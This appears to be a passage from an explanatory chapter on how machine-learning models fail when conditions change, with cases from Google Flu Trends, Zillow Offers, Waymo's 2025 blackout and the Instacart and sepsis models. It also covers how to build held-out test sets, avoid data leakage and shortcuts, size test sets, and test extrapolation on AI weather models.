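| Method | Whole period | 2009 pandemic | 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu Trends | 2.22 | 0.77 | 4.45 |
| CDC figures from the last three weeks | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.19 |
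| Flu Trends plus those three CDC figures | 0.91 | 0.58 | 1.28 |
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Over the whole period, repeating the CDC's figure from the previous week would have given less than half the error of Flu Trends. This assumes that the figure is already out, although the CDC can take up to three weeks to publish it. In 2012–13, a model that combined the Flu Trends estimate with recent CDC figures did worse than one that used the CDC figures alone. ARGO did better partly because it could change the weight of each search separately, instead of only adding CDC data to the finished estimate.

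The test favours ARGO somewhat, because its designers ran it on past data and knew how Flu Trends had failed. ARGO also made the same kind of mistakes as Flu Trends. It underestimated the first week of the 2009 outbreak and corrected itself a week later. When searches surged in 2012–13, ARGO missed the peak by one week and Flu Trends by about four.

ARGO still depends on Google, and Yang and colleagues warn that any abrupt change to the search engine would affect ARGO's accuracy. They also found that one of their sources, the public Google Trends website, gave different figures for the same past weeks depending on when they downloaded them. They repeated the analysis with downloads from 25 different days, and ARGO still outperformed the alternatives on average. A supplier can also withdraw a service, as Google did with Flu Trends in 2015.

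### Zillow Offers and the price of a home months ahead

ARGO can correct itself because the official figure arrives within weeks. A company that buys homes to resell waits much longer to find out what they are worth. Zillow, a US property company, ran such a business, called Zillow Offers. It bought homes, renovated them and put them back on the market, so each offer it made depended on a forecast of the later selling price.

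Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It then reduced the book value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had bought homes that quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow, 2021). It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it would buy that quarter. It had stopped making new offers in October, so it had presumably agreed to these purchases earlier. In November it announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut a quarter of its staff.

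The write-down averages about $31,000 for each of the 9,680 homes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 homes for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 per home. On these rough figures, the company had overpaid by about 8%.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the forecasts and said home prices had been far more unpredictable than the company expected. Prices had soared during the pandemic, and a buyer could lose money even if they kept rising, but more slowly. Suppose a company expects a $400,000 home to gain 1.5% a month for five months, so it forecasts a selling price of about $431,000. If the home gains only 0.3% a month, it sells for about $406,000, and an offer based on the forecast could easily be $25,000 too high.

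That explanation fits the write-down, but at least three others could have contributed to it.

One is adverse selection, in which the owners who accept an offer are disproportionately those whose homes the buyer has overvalued. Suppose half of a company's offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low, so that its average error is zero. If 80% of the owners who receive a high offer accept it, but only 20% of those who receive a low one do, the company overpays by an average of $12,000 per home it buys. Testing the pricing model on all homes would not reveal this problem, but a list entry for the outcome would, because the entry would have to record that owners decide which homes the company gets.

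Purchasing policy is another possible cause. A company can buy too many homes even with a reasonable forecast if it ignores how uncertain the forecast is. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that Zillow had told investors the business would become consistently profitable only at a large scale. Zillow eventually decided that reaching this scale would take too much capital. The same forecasting error would have cost much less if Zillow had bought fewer homes.

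The third is a shortage of people to renovate and sell the homes. Zillow first attributed the October pause to a labour shortage. *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (Krechevsky, 2021) reports that the home-buying division's revenue was $1.2 billion, against a forecast of about $1.45 billion, and that the company blamed the shortfall mainly on limited capacity for renovation and resale. A backlog explains late revenue more directly than it explains overpaying. It can still make a forecast worse, because a company that planned to sell a home after three months and sells it after six has used a price forecast for the wrong date.

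The totals Zillow published are not enough to determine how much each cause contributed. To separate the causes, an investigator would need the forecast for every home Zillow made an offer on, including those whose owners refused, as well as the price paid, the eventual selling price and the time between purchase and sale. Large errors on accepted offers but not on refused ones would point to adverse selection. Errors that grew the longer Zillow held a home would point to the market or the backlog. If the errors were no larger than the company had planned for, the purchasing policy would be the more likely cause.

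Each explanation also suggests a signal a company could watch before the losses reach its accounts. A rise in the share of owners who accept its offers may mean that it is offering too much. A longer wait between purchase and listing points to a backlog. Buyers agree to prices before sales close, so staff can compare those prices with the forecasts every week. In the third quarter, Zillow was buying about 745 homes a week. At that rate, a company that waited three months for completed sales would have bought nearly 10,000 homes before it learned of the error.

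### Grocery shelves and bank models in 2020

Instacart, a US grocery delivery company, learned of its errors much sooner. Its shoppers mark each item in an order as found or not found, and a model uses these records to predict whether a product will be in stock at a particular store. Vanian (2020) reports in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* that a measure of the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% starting in mid-March 2020.

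Customers had begun to stockpile toilet paper, hand sanitiser, eggs and other staples. Instacart also attributes the errors to supply disruptions and labour shortages, which made stock levels change quickly. The change was at least partly concept shift, because a product that had almost always been in stock at a store could now be missing on most days.

Instacart's engineers had been training the model on several weeks of records. They cut this to ten days at most, accepting less data so that it would be more recent. They also produced new predictions every hour instead of every three hours, and adjusted the model's settings. By June the measure was back to about 85%, still eight points below its old level. Because the engineers made several changes at once, it is unclear which helped most.

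Many stores were also limiting how many of an item each customer could buy. Past records of found and missing items don't reflect a new limit on the day a store introduces it, so Instacart built a tool that let retailers send their limits directly, and used it to track limits across more than 25,000 stores. Getting such a rule from whoever sets it is faster than waiting for a model to learn it from new records.

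The evidence on banks is less detailed. A Bank of England survey from August 2020 covered 26 banks that held about 88% of UK bank assets. About nine of them (35%) said that the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*). Bholat and colleagues think the likely reason was the sharp change in economic conditions, including higher unemployment and postponed mortgage payments, which also forced banks to recalibrate traditional models.

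The 35% is the share of banks that noticed a problem, and the survey did not measure how much accuracy their models lost. The figure is weak evidence that the other banks' models were unaffected. A bank whose borrowers were on payment holidays might not yet have seen the defaults that would expose a failing credit model, and others may have had few models in use. *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models*, a later Bank of England article on the survey, concludes that banks need more continuous monitoring than one-off validation provides.

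Government policy also changed the data that banks would later train models on. Under the Bounce Back Loan scheme, the UK government guaranteed 100% of each loan, and lenders did not assess whether applicants were creditworthy. The scheme's repayment records cover a different group of borrowers from those a bank would normally accept. A dependency list should give the dates of such a scheme so that whoever retrains the model can separate those loans from the rest.

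Instacart could retrain its model within days because every order gave it fresh outcome data. Organisations without such data had to respond in other ways. For example, one US hospital switched off its sepsis alerts.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

A model may also depend on the people and services that help when it is unsure. Waymo's driverless taxis are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put hundreds of signals out of action, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes social media videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

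Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, a figure that presumably counts every crossing. At some signals, a car requested confirmation before proceeding. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. The company eventually suspended its service in the area and told the cars to pull over and park.

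Such a system can fail suddenly. Suppose a company can answer 60 requests an hour. If cars send 50 an hour, they seldom wait long, but if they send 80, the backlog grows by 20 every hour. After three hours, 60 requests are waiting and the next car has to wait an hour. Each car may be behaving as it did in earlier tests, which would have missed the problem if they involved only a few cars or a few dark signals at a time.

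The relevant entry in a dependency list would be the company's capacity to answer requests. It should state how many requests the company can handle per hour, and how many would arrive if every car in the city met dark signals at once. Staff would have to update the entry as the fleet grew. They can write such entries for events the company has never experienced, including record-breaking weather.

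Three days after the power cut, Waymo announced that it was updating all its cars to give them information about regional outages and let them cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and update its training for police, firefighters and other first responders. Its account does not give the number of requests, the length of the delays or the number of cars that blocked traffic, so it is hard to judge whether these changes would be enough in another outage of that size. The update should reduce the number of requests, but the cars will now need accurate and timely information about which areas have lost power. The source of that information needs its own entry in the list, with a note on whether it would keep working during a power cut.

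## Building a test set that resembles the place of use

A dependency list records what may change around a model. A tester can use it to decide which past cases to keep out of training, so that the test includes some of those changes. A random split removes those changes from the test, because it puts cases from every hospital, month, person and device in both the training and test sets.

Suppose a collection holds ten X-rays of each patient, and a developer randomly assigns 80% of the X-rays to training and 20% to testing. For any test X-ray, the chance that none of that patient's other nine X-rays is in the training data is about 0.2⁹, or less than one in a million. A model that has memorised the shape of each patient's ribs, and whether that patient was ill, can use this on almost every test image, but not on X-rays of new patients.

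### Choosing what to hold out

*Checklist for reporting ML-based science*, by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, begins with the question of which population a claim is about. A tester can likewise begin by writing down where, when and on whom the model will be used. The test data should then be new to the model in the same ways as the data it will receive in use.

| How the model will be used | What to hold out | What a random split would share |
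|---|---|---|
| On future cases at the same site | The latest period | The conditions of every month |
| On people who are not in the records | All records of some people | Each person's anatomy or habits |
| At sites that supplied no data | All records from some sites | Each site's patients, equipment and coding rules |
| With equipment bought later | All records from some devices | Each device's image or signal quality |

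The tester puts all the data from each person, site or device into either the training set or the test set before anyone fills in missing values or selects inputs. The tester then searches for duplicates and for identifiers that appear in both sets. After that, nobody should use the test set until the model is finished.

If the place of use will differ from the training data in several ways, the test cases must differ in all of those ways at once. A model meant for a new hospital next year should be tested on cases from a hospital that supplied no training data, all of them later than the training cases. This wastes data, because the tester cannot use the held-out hospital's early records or the other hospitals' late ones.

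To hold out a later period, the developer picks a cut-off date, trains on cases before it and tests on cases after it. Repeating this with successive dates is called forward chaining. For example, the developer trains on 2021 and tests on 2022, then trains on 2021–22 and tests on 2023. If outcomes take time to appear, the training data needs to end some time before the cut-off. When the label is whether a borrower defaults within a year, for instance, nobody would yet have known the labels of loans made in the 12 months before the cut-off.

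Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured how much a random split inflates AUROC by ignoring time, using 14 datasets with genuine timestamps. The inflation averaged 0.023 and was close to zero on datasets without real change over time. An average over 14 datasets is a weak guide to any particular case. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a model for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays from a single institution. Its AUROC was 0.76 on data from the collection used to build it, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on a collection that ran to January 2022. The two periods overlapped, so a test on only later cases might have shown a larger fall.

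When one person supplies many records, it is important to keep all of them in either the training set or the test set. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026), a paper on drones that recognise gestures, notes that having the same people in both sets causes no visible error. The signs of this overlap are unusually high accuracy, very smooth learning curves and a lack of confusion between similar classes.

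A developer with data from only a few sites can hold out each site in turn, train on the rest, and report each result separately. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* describes testing in stages, each further from the training data. The researchers trained models on one UK dataset, then tested them on data from an independent hospital trust in Leeds, and then on data from a Spanish hospital.

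### The main kinds of leakage

Leakage is information in training or testing that would not be available when the model is used. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) sorts eight types of leakage into three groups.

In one group, the test data influence the training. This happens when a developer has no separate test set, processes all the data together before splitting them, uses all the data to select inputs, or leaves copies of the same case in both the training and test sets. The last problem also occurs when a language model has seen benchmark questions during training. When an outcome is rare, developers sometimes oversample it by adding artificial cases blended from similar real ones, which can create near-copies. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) describes earlier work in which developers did this before splitting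 the data, so near-copies ended up in both sets and raised the test score.

Leakage also occurs when an input reveals the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included drugs used to treat it. A tester can check when each value enters the record and remove any that arrive after the prediction would be made. A tester can also train a model on each input alone and investigate any input that predicts the outcome almost perfectly.

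In the remaining three types, the test set is drawn from the wrong cases. The test cases may be older than the training cases, come from the same people as the training cases, or be an unrepresentative sample. For example, one autism study left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier work did not count biased sampling as leakage, but they include it because it also makes the score too high.

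These errors differ greatly in size. Roth ran a correct and a leaky version of the same procedure on up to 2,047 public datasets, most of them small, and recorded the difference in AUROC:

| Error | Average rise in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Rescaling or encoding the inputs using all the data | 0.005 or less |
| Stopping training when the test score is best | 0.008 |
| Choosing the algorithm with the best test score | 0.013 |
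| Selecting inputs using all the data, where inputs are numerous relative to cases | 0.018 |
| Choosing the settings with the best test score | 0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten runs that differ only in their random starting point | 0.045 |

The error in the top row gets the most attention in textbooks but did the least harm. The two largest errors come from looking at the test score repeatedly and keeping the best result. Picking a lucky run gave no gain in datasets of about 5,000 cases, so this error is mainly a danger in small datasets. These results are averages over ordinary tables of data, and Roth leaves open whether they apply to images or text.

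### Leakage in published research

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 papers that had reported leakage in their own fields. Together the papers found errors in 294 studies across 17 fields. By May 2024, the running list on the researchers' website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 studies in 30 fields. Neither total shows what share of research has leakage, because the researchers looked for reviews that had found errors. Both are lower bounds, since most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

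To find out how much leakage can matter, Kapoor and Narayanan re-analysed research on predicting civil war. They kept only papers that predicted civil war, used separate test data and shared their complete code and data, which left 12 of the 124 they had found. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and these were the only four that claimed complex machine-learning models did better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method.

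In one of the four papers, the researchers filled in missing values in the training and test data together. In two others, the researchers incorrectly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and in the last, they used proxies for civil war itself as inputs. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the other, their lead over logistic regression in AUROC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

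These results seem to conflict with Roth's finding that processing all the data together does little harm. The likely explanation is that filling in missing values can reveal far more about the outcome than rescaling does. Suppose half the values in a column are missing, and a program fills each gap with the average for countries that had the same outcome. The filled-in values then reveal which countries had a war, in both the training and test sets. A tester should therefore check what data each processing step uses, even if steps of that kind are harmless on average.

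Comparing the models with a simple baseline, which any team can calculate in an afternoon, would also have raised doubts. According to *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* (2021), a blog post about an early draft of the re-analysis, the corrected models failed to beat a rule that predicts war wherever there was war the year before.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a sheet of 21 questions, which asks them to justify how they split the data, which inputs they used and how they chose the test cases. They found that the sheet would have exposed the leakage in all four papers. But researchers can fill it in wrongly, and a reviewer cannot check the answers without the code and data.

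### Chest X-rays and the hospitals they came from

A test set can overstate how well a model will perform elsewhere, even if it shares no patients with the training data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUROC was 0.931 on X-rays from the same two places, taken of patients who were not in the training data, but 0.815 on X-rays from a patient care network in Indiana.

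Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by their hospital had an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined test set. At these rates, about three-quarters of the patient pairs used to calculate that AUROC compare a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia to an NIH patient without it, and the rule ranks all of these correctly.

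Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital from the image, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays (99.95%) and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%). The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right were a strong clue, but most regions of the image were each enough to identify the hospital.

To test whether differences in pneumonia rates caused the inflated score, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients. In each set, half the patients came from each hospital and 5% of all patients had pneumonia, but the share of pneumonia cases from each hospital differed between sets.

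| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As a patient's hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network scored higher on test data from the hospitals it was trained on. Its estimated scores fell on the Indiana data, where the hospital didn't help predict the diagnosis, but these estimates have wide margins of error because the data contained only 39 pneumonia cases.

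The team could have found this problem without a third hospital. The network trained on both sources had an AUROC of 0.805 when they scored it on Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on NIH alone. Both are below the 0.815 it reached in Indiana, so its performance did not actually drop there. The combined score of 0.931 was too high because the network could raise it by telling the hospitals apart. Anyone who pools data from several sites should report the score within each one.

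Training and testing at a single hospital would not have removed such clues. Mount Sinai used one make of scanner on its wards and another in its emergency department, and a network could tell every time which department an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the ward X-rays and 32.8% of the emergency department's. The researchers noticed the visible differences between the scanners' images only after looking through them by hand. Scoring a model separately on each scanner's images would show how much it gains from the difference between scanners.

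### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, researchers who wanted to detect COVID-19 on X-rays often took images of infected patients from one source and images of everyone else from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly. Such a difference is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons that do not hold in use.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, copied this approach. They combined 408 COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 NIH X-rays taken before the pandemic. Their models did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images also did well on held-out images from their own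 dataset and badly on the other dataset, although the Spanish images all came from one region.

The researchers then looked for other explanations. The gap was the same in simpler models and in models tested with a stricter label, which counted a patient as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray. Maps of the areas that most affected the predictions highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the images and arrows added for publication. Such maps are only suggestive, so the team also edited the images. Replacing a marker with one in the style common among the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches did.

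DeGrave and colleagues also found that external validation, which tests a finished model on data from a place or period not used to build it, can miss shortcuts that work at many hospitals. If more men than women have the disease at both the old and new hospitals, a model that recognises a patient's sex from the X-ray will score better in both tests. Zech and colleagues describe a similar danger with a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube. A model that relies on the tube will score well at any hospital where most of the recorded patients have already been treated, but miss new arrivals who have not. Testers can check for such shortcuts by scoring the model only on patients without a tube, or only on patients of one sex.

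These problems were clearly widespread by 2021. A radiology review by Roberts and colleagues (2021) found pitfalls in all 62 papers it covered, according to a table of earlier reviews in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, the preprint of Kapoor and Narayanan's survey (2022). *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a systematic review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable models for medical imaging, and it names shortcuts as a major reason.

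Better data collection can remove at least some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether features such as sharpness and contrast could separate the COVID-19 images in a dataset from the others. These features separated the images in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A clean result applies only to the features the researchers checked.

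### A sepsis model from the US in Berlin

*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) tested neural networks trained on MIMIC-IV, a US intensive-care database, unchanged on BerlinICU. BerlinICU covers 40,132 stays in eight intensive-care units at the Charité hospital in Berlin between 2012 and 2021. Each hour, the networks estimated the risk that sepsis would begin within six hours. Their AUROC was 0.84 on a randomly chosen test set from the US database and 0.67 on BerlinICU.

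False alarms would have added considerably to staff's work. With the threshold set to reach 80% sensitivity and repeat alarms silenced for four hours, a patient without sepsis would have set off about 1.4 alarms a day in the US data and 3.4 in the Berlin data.

Part of the gap may come from the labels. The Berlin data had no laboratory cultures, so Do and colleagues inferred a suspected infection from at least three days of antibiotics. In the US data, only 74% of the sepsis patients had antibiotics for that long, so about a quarter of them would not have counted as sepsis patients under the Berlin rule. Rescoring the networks on the US data with the Berlin rule would show how much of the gap the difference in labels explains.

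The choice of comparison patients also affects the score. Patients without sepsis tend to look healthy just before they leave intensive care, so a model can easily give them a low risk. When the researchers compared patients at similar points in their stays, the US score fell by 0.06 while the Berlin score barely changed, which narrowed the gap from 0.17 to 0.11. Do and colleagues still prefer the original comparison, because hospitals monitor patients until they leave. They are more critical of a common alternative that scores each patient once, exactly six hours before sepsis begins, because nobody on a real ward knows when that is. The Berlin AUROC was 0.61 on that measure. A test set should therefore match the place of use in the timing of predictions as well as in the patients it includes.

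AUROC fell more in Berlin than in the same group's earlier tests. When they moved models trained on MIMIC-IV to two other European databases and another US one, AUROC fell by 0.07, 0.09 and 0.10. The drop in the other US database suggests that performance can fall substantially even within the same country.

### Whether ordinary test accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

Data from the place of use may be expensive or unavailable, but Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) argue in *Accuracy on the Line* that the ordinary test score often predicts performance there. They tested many models on ordinary and shifted data, and found that models that did better on one generally did better on the other. This held for variants of two standard photograph collections, satellite and wildlife images, and a synthetic task of estimating an object's position. It also held across model designs, training times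 and amounts of training data.

Where the pattern holds, a developer can use the ordinary test to choose between models, but the chosen model may not be accurate enough. Roth cites a 2019 study in which researchers built a new test set for ImageNet using the original collection method, and every model they tested scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it. The best model on the old test may still be a good choice, but its old score would mislead anyone deciding whether to use it.

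Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificially altered images and for a collection of tissue images. The pneumonia experiment is a more serious counterexample, because the five networks' ranking in Indiana was the exact reverse of their ranking at home (see the table of pneumonia rates). This comparison differs from Miller's in that Zech and colleagues changed the link between hospital and disease, and the wide margins of error in Indiana leave the exact order uncertain. Still, the result fits the explanation that relying more on a shortcut improves a network's performance at home and worsens it elsewhere.

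The Berlin study gives newer evidence against relying on the ranking. The neural networks beat logistic regression in every comparison on the US data. In Berlin, logistic regression came close to them or beat them in some comparisons, including the one that scored each patient six hours before sepsis.

The size of the change is also hard to predict. *Comparison of Severity of Illness Scores and Artificial Intelligence Models* lists models that predict deaths in intensive care. On outside data, one model's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81 and another's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. A third model's AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.94, although its outside test had only 200 patients.

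The correlation is a reasonable way to shortlist models when nothing suggests that they rely on a shortcut. Developers rarely know in advance whether a model does, so they should decide whether to use it based on how it performs on cases from the place of use or somewhere very similar.

### How many test cases are enough

A model that makes no mistakes in a small test may still fail often. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

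(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. If only 60 of those cases come from a particular subgroup, the rate for that subgroup could be as high as 5%. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 cases without a failure.

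Zech and colleagues' network for identifying hospital departments was right for all 449 emergency X-rays in its test. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.67% for its error rate. They reported a slightly higher limit, 0.82%, because they calculated a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

A single failure in 300 cases raises the limit to about 1.6%. A tester who discards that failure as a fluke and reports only the other 299 cases is misusing the rule.

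Which test cases count depends on the question. Only sick patients help estimate the share of sick patients a model misses, and even a large test set may include few of them. In Indiana, the pneumonia network trained on both hospitals caught 38 of 39 pneumonia cases at the threshold the researchers chose, and the 95% interval for its sensitivity ran from 86.5% to 99.9%. Kapoor and Narayanan found a similar problem in a civil-war study whose test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war. The reported AUROC was 0.85, but the interval they calculated ran from 0.66 to 0.95.

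Test cases also have to be independent. Three hundred X-rays of 30 patients provide much less information than X-rays of 300 patients. Cross-validation creates a related problem. The developer trains on most of the data, tests on the rest, and repeats this with a different part held out each time, so the rounds share training data. Roth found that the usual 95% confidence intervals calculated from cross-validation contained the correct value only 55% of the time.

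If a model will run at many hospitals, the number of hospitals in the test matters as well as the number of patients. Suppose a developer tests a model at three randomly chosen hospitals and it works at all of them. The 3/n approximation fails for so few hospitals, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63% for the share of hospitals where the model would not work. If it works at ten out of ten hospitals, the limit is still 26%, however many patients each hospital supplied.

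## Testing conditions that the training data do not contain

A test set can contain thousands of independent cases from the place where a model will be used, but no heatwave as hot as one the model will later have to predict. Predicting that heatwave requires the model to extrapolate, which means applying what it learned to cases outside the range of its training data.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) discusses two ways to define that range. The first treats each training case as a point on a graph, with temperature on one axis and wind speed on the other, for example. A new case is outside the range if it falls outside the smallest convex shape that encloses all the points. With hundreds of inputs, nearly every new case may fall outside that shape, and the shape is impractical to compute. Zhang and colleagues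 therefore use a stricter rule, which counts a case as outside the range only if at least one of its values is above the highest or below the lowest for that input in training. This rule is easy to apply but misses new combinations, such as a hot, windy day in a place where hot days have always been calm.

### Why held-out data from the same record are not enough

Suppose a developer has 10,000 independent cases and randomly puts 8,000 into training and 2,000 into the test set. The case with the highest value has a 20% chance of landing in the test set. Each test case has a 1 in 8,001 chance of exceeding the training maximum, so on average 2,000/8,001, or about 0.25, test cases do. Usually none do, and the test score then provides no information about extrapolation.

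Holding out a whole period of data tests a model on new conditions only if something new happened in that period. Google's engineers tested Flu Trends on held-out winters, but those winters were ordinary, so the test could not show how the model would perform in unusual ones.

### Removing a condition and retraining

A tester can simulate a missing condition by withholding one that the records contain. The tester first names the conditions that matter, starting from the dependency list, and picks one that occurs at least a few times in the records. The tester then removes those cases and the milder cases nearest to them from the training data, retrains the model, and tests it on the removed cases. For example, a bank could train a model that predicts defaults without data from 2008 and 2009, then test it on those years.

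After removing cases from the training data, the tester has to retrain the model from scratch, because a model that has already learned from those cases may retain what it learned. The tester also needs a control model, trained after removing the same number of cases at random. Otherwise a poor result might only mean that the model had less data. The tester should also run the ordinary test on both models to find out whether it would have revealed the problem.

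The result is indirect evidence about how a model will perform in the future. If a model trained only on mild recessions fails on a severe one, a model trained on severe recessions may well fail on something worse. If the first model succeeds, there is some reason to trust the second in conditions slightly worse than those in its training data, though those conditions may also differ in kind.

### A weather model trained without strong cyclones

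Weather forecasting is the clearest example of this procedure. Traditional forecasting programs solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere. An AI weather model instead learns from past weather how the atmosphere changes over the next few hours, and repeats that step to forecast days ahead. Most such models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

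In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether the AI model FourCastNet could forecast the strongest cyclones after training only on weaker ones. (A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the records.) They measured a cyclone's strength by its central air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. From the ERA5 data for 1979–2015, they removed every moment at which pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed 25% of the data and almost all cyclones of Category 3 and above on the five-category hurricane scale. For the control, they removed a random 25% of the data but kept every strong cyclone.

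The team trained five copies of each version, each starting from different random parameters, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018–2023. In ERA5, such storms have a central pressure below 970 hPa. The version trained on all the data and the control both forecast the storms fairly well, although their forecasts were somewhat too weak. In forecasts from the version trained without strong cyclones, the central pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the researchers started this version from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken.

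Hurricane Lee in 2023 was a typical case. Its winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. Almost all the forecasts from the full and control versions reached Category 5 pressure, while every forecast from the version trained without strong cyclones stayed above 980 hPa for five days. People in the storm's path would have been told to expect a moderate Category 3 storm, with no sign in the forecast that it was wrong.

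Ordinary testing would have missed the fault because the three versions scored similarly on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones, and forecast cyclone tracks about equally well. The control rules out a shortage of data as the explanation for the fault.

The reduced training data also contained pressures just as low, in storms outside the tropics. Those storms did not help, probably because they develop by a different process, so their wind and pressure are related differently. A tester who checked only whether the training data covered the full range of pressures would have found no gap.

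The experiment tested one model on one type of event. The team chose this model partly because it takes relatively little computation to train, but each copy still took about seven days on four graphics processors. The team trained 25 copies, including the versions described below, and used about 700 processor-days in total. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same limitation because those models learn in much the same way, but they did not test any others.

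Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, used a similar design and got a better result. Their model, StormGen, takes the first hours of a storm over southeast Texas and generates possible continuations. Before training, they removed the 96 storm sequences with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. They then generated 32 continuations of each. For a typical removed storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its real duration and peak intensity.

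However, StormGen has an easier task than a forecasting model. It supplies scenarios for flood planning, so it is useful if some of the 32 continuations resemble a severe storm, whereas a forecaster has to know which one to expect. The researchers also instructed the model to produce an extreme storm. And because they removed storms by their combination of duration and intensity, some of the removed storms may have had a duration and an intensity that were each within the training range.

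### Learning from other regions

Sun and colleagues also trained versions of FourCastNet on data that lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. In the missing basin, these versions did much better than the version trained without strong cyclones anywhere. They forecast that every tested storm there would intensify, and many of the forecast pressures were well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the version trained without that basin's strong cyclones did about as well as the full model. Its training data lacked about half of all the strong cyclones, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

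*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the same group's study of a flood in Dubai, calls this idea translocation. In April 2024, an area of 100 by 100 kilometres around the city received an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, according to ERA5. The most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. The AI model GraphCast forecast a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead.

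The researchers argue that GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai relied on what they call translocation, in which a model learns from equally strong storms of the same kind elsewhere, rather than on extrapolation from weaker storms near Dubai. The training data contained many such storms at similar latitudes in the Northern Hemisphere. The forecast also used inputs from as far away as the eastern Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, so the model does not learn about each place in isolation.

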